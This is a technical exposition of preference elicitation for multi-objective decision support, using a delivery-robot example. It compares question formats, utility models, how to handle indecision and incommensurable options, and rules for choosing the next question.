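A pairwise choice takes the least effort to answer, but it reveals little. The manager's answer is the same whether B is slightly better than C or far better. Asking about every pair soon becomes impractical, because n options make n(n − 1)/2 pairs. *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support* (2026) gives 105 judgements for 15 options, and the 75 traffic settings in Amsterdam would need 2,775. Choosing the pairs well makes most of these judgements unnecessary. If the robot's manager has linear utility and makes no mistakes, two or three questions identify the best policy.

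Even a pairwise choice can be hard when there are many objectives. With the 11 objectives in Amsterdam, the decision maker sees 22 numbers on the screen for each pair. Kivikangas, Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2025), who measured how the number of objectives affects this kind of choice, point out that the mental burden influences what people decide.

### Ranking and sorting

Zintgraf and colleagues compared four formats. In each, the person starts with two options and the software adds one more at every step:

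- **Pairwise:** the person compares the new option with the winner of the previous comparison.
- **Ranking:** the person inserts the new option into an ordered list of everything seen so far.
- **Clustering:** the person picks the best option and sorts the others into groups, such as good and bad.
- **Top-rank:** the person orders the best three and leaves the rest in one group.

The first experiment compared four question formats on simulated users with five objectives and randomly generated utility functions, most of them far from linear. The software fitted a flexible statistical model (a Gaussian process) to the answers. Over 100 runs, ranking, clustering and top-rank all led to better options than pairwise choice, and in fewer steps, especially when the simulated users made large errors. Ranking was generally the best, although with large errors its lead over clustering and top-rank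 was not statistically significant.

This comparison favours ranking in two ways. It counts steps, although a ranking step takes a real person longer than a pairwise one. The simulated user also judged every option again at each step, with new random errors, so the software received a new set of judgements each time. A real person would probably insert the new option into the existing list.

The next test used 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They chose among 50 job offers that differed in salary, days of working from home and length of probation. Each person followed a written description of an imaginary job seeker, so the researchers knew which offers were best. Participants had one minute each for pairwise comparison, ranking and clustering, in random order; the test left out top-rank. On average they answered about 15 pairwise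 questions, or 8 to 10 ranking or clustering questions. Ranking had an advantage in the simulation, but the people in this test found about equally good offers with all three formats.

Most participants found the effort acceptable in every format, though slightly more complained about ranking. They most often felt that the software understood them when they answered pairwise questions, but ranking was most often their first choice for a decision-making tool. Zintgraf and colleagues suggest that ranking gives people more control and lets them see earlier options next to new ones. Clustering was the least popular, although the researchers had expected it to be the easiest.

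In the Amsterdam application, two of the city's traffic experts answered questions about the 75 undominated settings, with no time limit, until they were satisfied. One began with pairwise choice, answering 22 questions in 4 minutes 6 seconds, and then answered 8 ranking questions in 1 minute 43 seconds. The other began with ranking, answering 12 questions in 6 minutes 14 seconds, and then answered 20 pairwise questions in 2 minutes 37 seconds. Both preferred ranking. Each spent longer on the format that came first, so the times are weak evidence of which format is faster.

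The two experts arrived at the same setting by ranking but at different ones by pairwise choice. This is encouraging for ranking, since each expert saw only a small part of the set. But two people are too few to show that a method is reliable, and nobody knew which setting either expert would have chosen after studying all 75. Two experts may also legitimately want different things, in which case agreement would be a bad sign. The settings came from traffic simulations, not reinforcement learning, so the study is evidence about choosing from a list of outcomes rather than judging a learned policy's behavior.

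For the robot, a ranking with F at the top would also show immediately that linear utility doesn't fit, because no weight makes F the best. Pairwise questions would show this only if they happened to compare F with both B and C.

### Comparing groups of recordings

Sorting seems to work better when the options are recordings. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that arranges recordings of a simulated robot by similarity and lets the user say which of two groups is better. Ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work spent 21 minutes with the tool and 21 minutes making pairwise choices. With groups, they supplied 86.7% more preferences and made slightly fewer errors (10.8% against 12.8%), but they found the tool harder to use. The increase overstates the benefit, because one judgement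 about two groups produces several preferences at once. Participants were also teaching the robot one behaviour with a known goal, not choosing among trade-offs.

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) tested group comparisons as a way to choose a trade-off. They trained one network to search simulated houses for an object, with weights on five objectives, including speed, thorough exploration and safety. People then gave feedback for five scenarios, such as finding something at midnight without waking a child. In a group comparison, each group contains recordings made with similar weights, which makes the difference between the groups easier to see. The researchers also inferred weights from one demonstration, in which a person steered the robot, and from one written instruction given to ChatGPT.

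| Input | Answers | Similarity to experts' weights | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choices | 50 | 0.358 | 0.552 |
| Groups of two | 25 | 0.935 | 0.650 |
| Groups of five | 10 | 0.862 | 0.588 |
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.707 | 0.556 |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.614 | 0.600 |

Similarity is 1 when the inferred weights have the same proportions as weights chosen by experts. The win rate is how often people who read a scenario chose the recording made with the weights inferred for it over one made for a different scenario, so guessing would give 0.5.

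Each of the three comparison formats used 100 recordings in total, so groups of two yielded more information from the same amount of watching. Pairwise choice needed 500 answers to reach a similarity of 0.897. Even so, the best win rate was only 0.65, so people often couldn't tell which recording suited the scenario.

### Minimum and target levels

The manager who needs a speed of 0.70 and a battery score of 0.55 could say so, and the software would select F. This format suits people who already think in limits. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (Chen, Truong and colleagues, 2025) describes Active-MoSH, a system for such cases that uses both hard bounds, which an option must not cross, and soft bounds, which are targets. Its main example is brachytherapy for cervical cancer, which places a source of radiation close to the tumour. A clinician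 might aim to cover 95% of the tumour but accept 90%, and aim to keep the bladder's dose below 513 centigrays (a unit of absorbed radiation) but rule out anything above 601.

Each objective scores 0 at its hard bound and 1 at its soft bound. Beyond the soft bound, the score rises at a quarter of the earlier rate and eventually levels off. An option that violates a hard bound scores minus infinity. With a hard bound of 0.55 and a soft bound of 0.75 on battery saving, F scores 0.2, C scores 0.75, D scores 1.125, and A and B score minus infinity. The software then combines the scores using weights, which it also has to learn.

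People rarely know the right levels in advance, so Active-MoSH shows a few options at a time and lets the person move one bound per round. It treats each move as a ranking of the options on the screen by their distance from the new bound. If the manager raises the battery minimum to 0.55, for example, the software infers that F is the most interesting option, followed by C, D and E. This inference is reasonable if the manager wants to give up as little speed as possible, but wrong if the manager only meant to exclude A and B and likes D best.

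The system also checks whether relaxing a requirement slightly would bring a worthwhile gain elsewhere. Suppose the manager has settled on F. Lowering the minimum speed from 0.70 to 0.65 would allow C, which saves 0.11 more battery. When shown this option, the manager either considers switching to C or confirms the choice of F.

In a user study, 21 people on Mechanical Turk chose computer-generated pictures for a magazine cover. They had to balance realism against vivid colour to match a written brief. They also rated each format from 1 to 5:

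| Format | Seconds per answer | Mental effort | Expressiveness | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | 2.8 | 2.75 | 3.20 | 3.83 |
| Full ranking | 11.5 | 2.25 | 2.58 | 3.50 |
| Partial ranking | 16.7 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 4.00 |
| Bounds | 9.7 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 4.50 |

People found bounds the most tiring format, but also the most expressive and trustworthy. Partial ranking took longer than full ranking, probably because people first had to decide which pictures to rank. After two rounds, participants using bounds had seen better pictures than those using pairwise choice or full ranking, although the differences were barely statistically significant. Two rounds with bounds take about as long as seven pairwise choices, so this result doesn't show that bounds save time. When Chen and colleagues repeated two of their simulations with each format's effort set to its measured time, bounds still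 did much better than pairwise choice on a brachytherapy problem (0.99 against 0.77, where 1 is ideal) but only slightly better on an engineering one (0.99 against 0.97).

They also tried to measure confidence by behaviour, dividing the round in which a good picture first appeared by the total number of rounds. The idea is that confident people stop soon after seeing a good picture. The average was 0.80 with the check for small concessions and 0.62 without it. But the score is also higher when a good picture takes longer to appear. If two people each stop two rounds after first seeing a good picture, the one who saw it in round 8 scores 0.8 and the one who saw it in round 2 scores 0.5.

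The medical test had six objectives: the doses to the tumour and to five healthy regions. One expert used all four formats to look for treatment plans for three past patients, with a limit of 30 minutes. The researchers scored the resulting plans against those that clinicians had approved at the time, with 1 meaning equally good on average. Bounds scored 1.11, full ranking 0.82, and partial ranking and pairwise choice 0.80 each. For one patient, the expert used bounds to find a plan with 96.0% tumour coverage and a bladder dose of 436.2 centigrays, both better than in the approved plan (95.6% and 457.8). With pairwise choice, the expert struggled to improve on 89.0% and 556.3.

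These differences are large and the setting is realistic, but they come from one person and three patients, and the plans came from an optimisation program rather than reinforcement learning. Doctors in this field also already work with numerical limits. A manager with no definite limits would have to invent some, and an invented hard bound can exclude the best policy.

### Exchange rates and the cost of a question

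The last question in the opening table asks for an indifference adjustment, a change to one objective that makes two options equally good. If the manager says C needs 0.10 more battery saving to match B, then 0.20 of speed is worth 0.30 of battery saving, which gives a weight of exactly 0.6. If that answer is off by 0.05 in either direction, the estimate is between 0.56 and 0.64 and the software still selects B. But the manager has to think about an invented policy, here (0.65, 0.80).

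An adjustment reveals more than a pairwise choice but takes more effort, so the better question is the one that provides more information per unit of effort. *QUIVER* (Burnat, 2026) automates this decision. Before each step, the program estimates how much each type of question would reduce its uncertainty about the weights and divides that by the effort required to answer. It asks for an adjustment only if the extra information outweighs the extra effort. It can also use part of its budget to evaluate a new design instead of asking a question.

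Burnat sets the cost of a pairwise question at 1, an adjustment at 1.15 and a design evaluation at 5. The 1.15 comes from an experiment by Burnat and others in which 83 roofing professionals needed about 15% more time and effort for adjustments, and it may not apply elsewhere. In the study by Chen and colleagues, moving a bound, a different task that also requires a number, took more than three times as long as a pairwise choice. When Burnat raised the relative cost of an adjustment from 1 to 3, adjustments fell from 23% to 10% of the questions.

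In tests on standard mathematical problems with simulated decision makers, QUIVER asked for adjustments 20% of the time on an easy problem and 35% of the time on the hardest one. On the hardest, its average regret was 2.82, compared with 3.90 for both the version that asked only pairwise questions and the version that asked only for adjustments. But there were only five runs, and the results varied by about 1.4 between runs, so the difference could be due to chance. The equal regret of the other two versions also suggests that the type of question mattered little. QUIVER's advantage may have come from asking fewer questions, since it asked about 36 and spent some 92% of its budget on evaluating designs, while the other two versions asked hundreds.

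Burnat also simulated fatigue by making each adjustment take more effort than the one before. The total number of questions fell from 159 to 70, and average regret rose from 0 to 0.14. However, tired people probably also make more mistakes, which this test left out. The simulated decision makers all had linear utility, so the test did not cover managers with thresholds. Weighing information against effort is sound, but a designer would need to measure both with real users.

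### Statements in plain language

Most people find it easiest to say what they want. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, one written instruction to ChatGPT gave the second-best win rate, ahead of 50 pairwise choices. But the resulting weights had a similarity of only 0.614 to the experts' weights, which may be worse than not asking at all. If the experts gave one objective 0.6 and the other four 0.1 each, as in several examples in the researchers' prompt, equal weights would score 0.71. These results date from 2023, and current language models would probably interpret the instructions better. Still, no model can recover a trade-off that the person didn't express. For example, "Quickly, but don't drain the battery" is compatible with at least A, B and C.

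Cao, Shi and Shroff (2026), in *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries*, prove a related limit for people who state their priorities repeatedly. Their example is someone who asks for a "cheap and clean hotel", which they treat as a ranking with price first and cleanliness second. In their model, the probability of naming objective i first is

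P(i first) = exp(cᵢ) / [exp(c₁) + exp(c₂) + … ]

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the person's weights, which don't have to sum to 1. Adding the same amount to every weight leaves these probabilities unchanged, so even an unlimited number of such statements reveals only the differences between the weights.

In the robot example, one manager might have weights of 0.25 on speed and 0.05 on battery saving, and another might have weights of 1.25 and 1.05. The difference is 0.20 for both, so each names speed as the priority about 55% of the time. But the first manager cares five times as much about speed as about battery saving and should get A, while the second cares almost equally about the two and should get B. Cao and colleagues show that a program relying only on priority statements will keep choosing badly for some users, however long it runs.

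Requiring the weights to sum to 1 would remove this ambiguity, because a difference of 0.20 could then only mean 0.6 and 0.4. But that works only if the software can convert how often a person names each objective into a difference in weight, and measuring that frequency would take many statements. In practice, the manager says once that speed matters more. Any weight on speed above 0.5 fits that statement, so both A and B remain possible.

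Cao and colleagues solve the problem by combining priority statements with ratings of options that the program then selects. The statements determine the differences between the weights, and the ratings supply the missing amount. Asking for reasons is another way to get more from each answer. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024), people playing mushroom foragers chose between mushrooms, and some also said which features they preferred or described their preferences in words. A manager who picks C "because it almost never needs recharging at lunchtime" reveals a possible threshold that the choice alone would not.

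For the robot, a sensible approach would be to start with a plain statement, apply any firm limits, and then ask the manager to rank a few of the remaining policies. If the manager finds ranking tiring, pairwise choices are a reasonable substitute, since participants in the job-offer study did about equally well with both.

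## Estimating the person's trade-offs from the answers

Suppose the delivery robot's manager has chosen B over both A and C. If the manager has linear utility and never makes a mistake, the weight on speed must be between 0.5 and 0.75, and the company can install B. But people misread numbers, and they may choose either option when two are nearly equal, so the software needs a rule for how much to trust each answer. It also has to assume some form for the utility function, because otherwise it could infer almost nothing about the other policies from answers about a few.

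### A region of possible weights

The simplest method keeps every weight that fits the answers. B's utility minus C's is 0.4w − 0.2. Choosing B means this difference is at least zero, so w is at least 0.5. With three objectives, the possible weights form a triangle, and each answer cuts a piece off it along a straight line. With more objectives, the region has more dimensions, but the cuts are still flat.

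To allow for mistakes, Zilberstein and colleagues assume that each answer is right to within a margin δ. If the person prefers x to y, the software concludes only that

u(x) − u(y) ≥ −δ

where u is the utility. With δ = 0.02, "B over C" puts w above 0.45 instead of 0.5, and "B over A" puts it below 0.80 instead of 0.75. People can also answer "too close to call", which the software takes to mean that the two utilities differ by at most δ. For B and C, that answer would put w between 0.45 and 0.55.

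For a single estimate, the cutting-plane part of their method uses the region's analytic centre. This point maximises the product of all the weights and all the margins by which it satisfies the answers' inequalities, which keeps it away from the region's edges. For the robot, the centre is 0.77 after the answer "B over C" and 0.61 once "B over A" is added. At 0.77 the best policy would be A, so software that stopped after one answer would select a policy the manager had not yet seen.

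If every answer is within the margin δ, the true weight is always inside the region, and the size of the region limits the error. A single larger mistake breaks this guarantee. For example, a manager with a weight of 0.6 gets 0.04 more utility from B than from C. If the manager picks C by accident and δ is 0.02, the region ends at 0.55 and later answers cannot restore 0.6. A margin of 0.05 would have kept 0.6 in the region, but then a correct answer of "B over C" would rule out only weights below 0.375.

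*Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (Vayanos, Ye and colleagues, 2020) instead shares one error budget among all the answers. With a budget of 0.06 for three answers, the accidental choice of C can use 0.04, and the weight of 0.6 remains possible if the other two answers need no more than 0.02 in total. A separate margin of 0.02 for each answer would have excluded that weight, although the three margins also add up to 0.06.

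The budget has to grow with the number of questions. If the noise in each utility is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02, the formula gives a budget of about 0.15 for ten questions at 95% confidence. One answer could have used the whole budget, so a single "B over C" rules out only weights below 0.125. Three such answers would have to share the budget, so they would rule out all weights below 0.375.

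Vayanos and colleagues compare this with an earlier method that limits how many answers can be wrong but not by how much. They consider the earlier method too cautious, since people seldom make a large mistake when one option is clearly better. But someone answering in a hurry may press the wrong button, which can be a very large mistake, so the earlier method may suit that person.

### A probability for each weight

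A region treats a weight as either possible or impossible. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes it possible to say how probable each weight is. It assumes that people choose the better option more often when the difference in utility is larger:

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[u(x) − u(y)]))

The parameter β describes how reliably the person chooses the option they prefer. At zero, they are equally likely to choose either option, and at very high values they almost never choose the wrong one.

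The software starts with a probability for each weight, called the prior. After each answer it multiplies the prior by the probability that someone with that weight would have given the answer, and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the result is the posterior. Suppose the manager's weight is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, all equally likely, and the sharpness is 10. The manager says "B over C":

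| Weight on speed | Prior | u(B) − u(C) | P("B over C") | Prior × P | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | −0.12 | 0.23 | 0.058 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | −0.04 | 0.40 | 0.100 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.192 | 0.38 |

Under this model, mistakes are most common when they reduce utility the least. For example, a manager whose weight is 0.6 gives the wrong answer about 40% of the time, but choosing C instead of B lowers this manager's utility by only 0.04.

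If the manager then says "B over A", the four probabilities become 0.17, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.27. These two answers would determine the best policy if the manager made no mistakes, but 42% of the probability is still on weights below 0.5, for which B is not the best policy. B is still the right selection for now because, with linear utility, a policy's expected utility depends only on the average weight, and B has the highest utility at the current average of 0.54.

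The result depends heavily on the sharpness. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) also sets it to 10 for simulated users. For the robot this looks too low, because a manager who cared only about speed would still choose C over B 12% of the time, even though C scores 0.65 on speed and B scores 0.85. With a sharpness of 50, the posterior after "B over C" would be 0.00, 0.06, 0.44 and 0.50. Too high a sharpness lets one mistaken answer mislead the software, while too low a sharpness leads to unnecessary questions.

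The model also works when the person picks one of several options. The probability of picking an option is its exp(u/T) divided by the sum of exp(u/T) over all the options, where the temperature T is 1 divided by the sharpness. At a temperature of 0.1, a manager with a weight of 0.6 who sees B, F and C together picks B 41% of the time, F 31% and C 28%. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (Yang, Rehn and colleagues, 2025) uses this version to help developers balance a machine-learning model's accuracy against the privacy of the people in its training data.

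The usual Bradley–Terry model treats the noise in each answer as independent. If that were true, the company could ask about B and C a hundred times and estimate the weight from how often the manager chose B. But a manager would remember the first answer and repeat it. The software would count each repeat as new evidence, so its estimate would appear much more certain than one answer justifies.

### A Gaussian process for curved utilities

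The calculations so far have used linear utility, so they could never select F. Zintgraf and colleagues drop that assumption and estimate the utility function itself, using a Gaussian process. This model gives every value vector a normal distribution, whose mean is the current estimate of its utility and whose variance measures the uncertainty. A second function, the kernel, determines how closely the utilities of two value vectors go together. They use the squared exponential kernel

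k(v, v′) = s² exp(−‖v − v′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where ‖v − v′‖ is the distance between the two vectors, s is how far utilities typically vary and ℓ is the distance over which they remain similar. With ℓ = 0.3, the utilities of F and B have a prior correlation of 0.89, and those of F and E have a correlation of 0.05. An answer about B therefore reveals a good deal about F and almost nothing about E.

For comparisons they assume that the person adds an independent, normally distributed error to each utility and picks the option with the higher total. This gives the probit likelihood:

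P(x over y) = Φ([u(x) − u(y)] / σ√2)

Here σ is the standard deviation of each error, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The curve is nearly the same as Bradley–Terry's, with a σ of about 0.12 corresponding to a sharpness of 10. The important difference between the methods is therefore the form of the utility function rather than of the noise.

No exact formula exists for the updated distribution, so Zintgraf and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which finds the most probable set of utilities and fits a normal distribution around it. If all the estimates start at zero and ℓ is 0.3, the answer "B over C" raises the estimates for A and B, lowers those for C and D, and slightly lowers the one for E. The estimate for F does not change, because F is equally far from B and C. If the manager then chooses F over both, F's estimate becomes the highest.

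People sometimes contradict themselves, especially when they reorder a ranking. The software keeps both answers, and removing contradictory answers made no significant difference in the simulations.

### What the model gains from "more is better"

A Gaussian process that starts from zero initially treats a slow robot with a flat battery as no worse than a fast one with plenty of charge. Zintgraf and colleagues correct this in two ways. First, they replace the zero starting guess with a linear function that gives every objective equal weight. For the robot, this would rank B and C first, just ahead of F. The kernel still lets the function depart from this guess as answers come in.

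The software also adds virtual comparisons, ranking each policy it shows between two impossible options, the all-worst and the all-best. These comparisons follow from monotonicity and require no answers from the person. They don't enforce monotonicity everywhere, so the estimate could still place a dominated policy slightly above the one that dominates it.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested both additions on simulated users, averaging over all four question formats. The linear guess led to good options much sooner. But when the software kept the guess throughout, it eventually did worse than software that had started from zero, because the guess pulled the estimates towards a straight line that didn't fit the user. Virtual comparisons helped without this drawback. The best combination used the linear guess for the first five questions and virtual comparisons throughout.

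The simulated users in this test were unusually reliable. With a σ of 0.01, they would answer correctly more than 99% of the time when two utilities differed by 0.04. With noisier answers, it might be better to keep the linear guess for longer than five questions, and Zintgraf and colleagues say they want a more principled rule for dropping it. The evidence from real people doesn't settle when to drop the guess, because the job-offer experiment used a zero guess, and the Amsterdam study used both additions but had no version without them for comparison.

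### How much flexibility to allow

Linear utility is useful even when a flexible model can represent all the same preferences, because it takes fewer questions to estimate. With d objectives, it has only d − 1 unknown numbers. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that estimating them to within ε requires a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to d log(1/ε).

A counting argument gives a lower bound on the number of questions. If each question has three possible answers, Q questions can produce at most 3^Q different sequences of answers, and each weight vector that the software has to distinguish must have its own sequence. With six objectives and a precision of 0.05, there are very roughly 20⁵, or 3.2 million, such vectors, so the minimum is about 14 questions.

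They also prove that arbitrary monotonic utilities can be far harder. Their proof uses an even number of objectives and the outcomes that score equally well on half of them and zero on the others. There are 20 of these outcomes with six objectives, 252 with ten and 184,756 with twenty. None dominates another, so a person could accept any collection of them (utility 1) and reject every other outcome in the range that the proof considers (utility 0) without violating monotonicity. Finding the outcome with the highest total utility for two such people means discovering whether any outcome is acceptable to both. In the worst case, the number of bits the two must exchange is proportional to the number of these outcomes, so it grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

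This result is about a problem with two people, an exact optimum and a continuous range of outcomes. One person could solve the problem by naming an acceptable outcome, but if that person only answers comparisons, the search can still be long. If just one of the 252 outcomes is acceptable, the search could take 126 questions, because each question can test at most two outcomes.

The person can still choose from a short list, whatever their utility function. If their answers are consistent, they can find their favourite among n policies in n − 1 questions by comparing each policy with the best so far. That takes five questions for the robot's six policies and 79 for a set of 80. Training new policies would require a utility function over all possible outcomes, and the proof is a good reason not to try to learn a completely arbitrary one. Zilberstein and colleagues use linear utility instead,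 which predicted most of the choices people made in their transplant study.

Real preferences are also much smoother than the ones in the proof. A Gaussian process uses this smoothness by giving similar outcomes similar utilities. This works poorly for a manager with strict thresholds, who finds F acceptable but its neighbours B and C useless, though direct comparisons can correct the resulting errors. Even so, with 11 objectives and only about 20 answers, most of the utility function remains a guess.

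Yang and colleagues use a form between the two, the Chebyshev utility function. It divides each score by a weight and takes the smallest result:

u = min(speed / w₁, battery saving / w₂), with w₁ + w₂ = 1

This function counts only the objective that is lowest relative to its weight. It has no more unknown numbers than linear utility, but it can make any policy on the Pareto front the best. With w₁ = 0.556 and w₂ = 0.444, F scores 1.33, C scores 1.17 and B scores 1.13. However, it requires another strong assumption, that extra speed is worth nothing to this manager while battery saving is the lowest objective relative to its weight.

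Allowing for error in the answers can hide that the utility function has the wrong form. Without that allowance, a manager's choice of F over both B and C would expose the problem. But at w = 0.5, F is only 0.01 worse than either of them, so with a margin of 0.01 or more, the region of possible weights still contains 0.5 and the software treats a real threshold as noise. The Bradley–Terry model also treats it as noise at any finite sharpness. It therefore seems wise to fit both linear and Chebyshev utilities to the same answers, which takes little computation, and to show the person the policies on which the two fits differ.

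### When the person can't decide

Zilberstein and colleagues and Vayanos and colleagues both take indecision to mean that the person values the options almost equally. The Bradley–Terry formula doesn't account for indecision, although later extensions allow ties. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a 2025 paper on moral choices by people and language models, mentions other reasons people can have for not choosing, including unresolved moral conflict, uncertainty about how to weigh competing values and a need to think further.

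In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested the near-equality reading with 15 questions about which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. Sixty people had to choose a patient, and another 62 could flip a coin instead. For each question, the researchers called the patient with more votes the majority patient.

| Group | Votes for majority patient | Votes for minority patient | Coin flips | Majority share without flips | Majority share with flips split equally |
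|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced to choose | 751 | 149 | – | 83% | 83% |
| Could flip a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 | 89% | 77% |

If a coin flip meant that the patients were equally deserving, splitting the flips equally between them should reproduce the forced group's 83%, but it gives 77%. Dropping the flips gives 89%. To get 83%, about 71% of the flips would have to go to the majority patient, so many people who flipped a coin probably did favor one patient. Both differences from 83% are statistically significant in the researchers' test, but that test treats each person's 15 answers as independent, which exaggerates the certainty.

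The leaning is clear in one of their examples, where two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. People who had to choose overwhelmingly picked the lighter drinker, but most of those who could flip a coin did so. They presumably saw the difference and thought it unfair to choose on that basis.

In a second study, McElfresh and colleagues fitted several explanations to the answers of 106 people who had flipped a coin at least once, and none worked for everyone. The near-equality explanation fitted 27% of them best, and 21% seemed to flip when both patients were strong candidates. A neural network fitted another 28% best, but it had mostly memorised the answers and did poorly on new ones. The improvements over the standard choice model were small. That model gave a typical new answer a probability of about 0.41, and the near-equality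 model gave it 0.43.

Flanigan and Si distinguish conflict from indifference by adding up the evidence for each option instead of keeping only the difference. For a manager with a weight of 0.5, speed favours B over C by 0.10 and battery saving favours C by 0.10. Between C and a policy at (0.66, 0.69), each objective contributes only 0.005. The Bradley–Terry model gives a 50% chance in both cases, but the manager might agonise over the first choice (conflict) and not care at all about the second (indifference). Flanigan and Si prove that standard choice models are the special case of theirs in which neither conflict nor indifference affects the answers.

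To see whether people experience such conflict, they examined transcripts of earlier interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney decisions. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20, and on at least two of the three decisions in 8. One participant said of such a choice, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Hedging is common in ordinary speech, so these figures probably overstate real conflict.

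Forcing an answer can distort the estimate if people settle conflicts by a rule the model doesn't include, such as always following one favourite objective. In simulations by Flanigan and Si, the damage was large on some measures and modest on others. Letting the simulated people report indecision avoided the problem and considerably reduced the number of questions, even when the report didn't distinguish conflict from indifference. This makes sense because "I can't decide" places the weight close to a tie, whereas a choice shows only which side of the tie it is on. To get this benefit, the software must be given, or be able to estimate, how close to a tie a person has to be before giving that answer. The results of McElfresh and colleagues suggest that this will vary from person to person.

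### When neither option is better and they are not equal

A more fundamental objection is that some options may be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying to look after his mother. Even a perfect forecast of both outcomes might not have told him which to choose.

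If two options can be incommensurable for a person, all the models above are wrong in the same way. A utility function gives each option a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The Pareto front doesn't show which options are incommensurable, because the person may also value two options on it equally or clearly prefer one.

Philosophers use the small-improvement test to distinguish incommensurability from equality. Suppose the manager can't choose between B and C, and the company then offers a slightly better C. If B and C were exactly equal, the improved C would be better than B, so if the manager still can't choose, the original two were not exactly equal.

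The test is harder to apply to noisy answers. For someone with a weight of 0.5, adding 0.02 to C's battery score raises its utility by only 0.01. That is too little to overcome a margin of 0.02, so the manager's hesitation would prove nothing. The improvement has to be large enough for the manager to say confidently that the new C beats the old one. If the manager still can't choose between the new C and B, imprecise judgement becomes a less convincing explanation.

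Some philosophers reply that a best option always exists and the person just doesn't know which it is. On that view, a probability distribution over weights is the right model, and more thought or better questions should narrow it. Others treat "better than" as a vague term with no sharp boundary, and some economists regard incomplete preferences as a form of bounded rationality. Wang denies that the student's difficulty comes from missing information or faulty reasoning and says most philosophers in the field agree, but doesn't try to refute the opposing view.

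A proposal that Wang takes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz is easier to use. A person may regard several ways of weighting the objectives as permissible, and two options are incommensurable if each is better under some of the permissible weightings. Wang suggests building a system with several sets of weights that reports a preference only when the same option is better under all of them. If the manager regards every weight from 0.45 to 0.60 as permissible, the system would report that B is better than A but would report no preference between B and C. Raising both of C's scores by 0.02 would not change that, but raising them by 0.05 would lead the system to report a preference for C.

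The software should treat this range differently from a region of possible weights, even though the two look the same. A region represents uncertainty about one true weight, so it makes sense to keep asking questions until the region is small. If every weight in the range is permissible, the person's answers to further questions about B and C would be arbitrary, and the software would wrongly treat them as evidence of a more precise preference.

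Wang doubts that adding "incommensurable" as an answer would work, because few people can distinguish it from uncertainty or indifference without training. This is a serious problem for a public survey, but it is easier to avoid with one decision maker, because the software can offer a plain "I can't decide" and then show an improved version of one option. If the manager's range really is 0.45 to 0.60, the choice between B and C hardly matters, because neither loses more than 0.04 at any weight in that range. Much more may depend on such a choice when the policies allocate organs, and the decision maker should be told that the answers so far don't determine which policy is better.

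## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

The delivery robot's six policies form 15 pairs, and a set of 80 policies forms 3,160. The software has to pick the few pairs worth asking about, and the best choice depends on how the answers will be used. The table applies five common rules to the robot's policies before the manager has answered any questions. It assumes that utility is linear and that the manager makes no mistakes. Where a rule needs probabilities, it also assumes that every weight on speed from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

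| Rule | Best first question | Effect of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the remaining weights | B or C? | Range of weights shrinks from 1 to 0.5 |
| Maximise expected information | B or C? | 1 bit |
| Maximise expected improvement | C or D? (or B or E?) | Expected utility rises from 0.675 to 0.759 |
| Maximise worst-case utility | B or C? | Guaranteed utility rises from 0.65 to at least 0.675 |
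| Minimise worst-case regret | Any of 11 pairs | Worst-case regret falls from 0.30 to at most 0.10 |

### Learning the weights or learning enough to choose

B and C tie at a weight of 0.5, so either answer to "B or C?" removes half of the range. With more objectives, the possible weights form a solid region, and researchers usually choose a question that cuts it near its centre, across its longest direction. Vayanos and colleagues trace this idea to marketing surveys, where each question is chosen to shrink the region as much as possible.

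Expected information does the same job with probabilities. It measures how uncertain the answer is now, minus how uncertain it would still be if the software knew the weight:

information = H(P) − average of H(P_w), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Here P_w is the probability that a manager with weight w picks the first policy, and P is the average of P_w over all the weights. The unit is the bit, the information in a fair coin toss. If the manager never makes a mistake, the second term is zero and the best question is the one whose two answers are closest to equally likely.

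Expected improvement instead measures how much better the selected policy will be, on average, after the manager answers. With no answers, the average weight is 0.5, and B and C both have an expected utility of 0.675. The software could ask about C and D, which tie at a weight of 0.375. If the manager picks D, the average weight falls to about 0.19 and the software selects E, with an expected utility of 0.79. If the manager picks C, the average weight rises to about 0.69 and the software selects B, with an expected utility of 0.74. Weighted by the chance of each answer, the expected utility is 0.759, compared with 0.750 for "B or C?". The question about C and D does better, even though it includes neither B nor E, because it separates out the low weights, at which B loses the most.

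The difference between the two aims is clearest after the manager has chosen B over both C and A. The weight is then between 0.5 and 0.75, and B is the best choice everywhere in that range. A rule that halves the range would still ask the manager to compare A and C, because they tie at the midpoint, 0.625. The answer would provide a full bit of information about the weight but couldn't change the selection.

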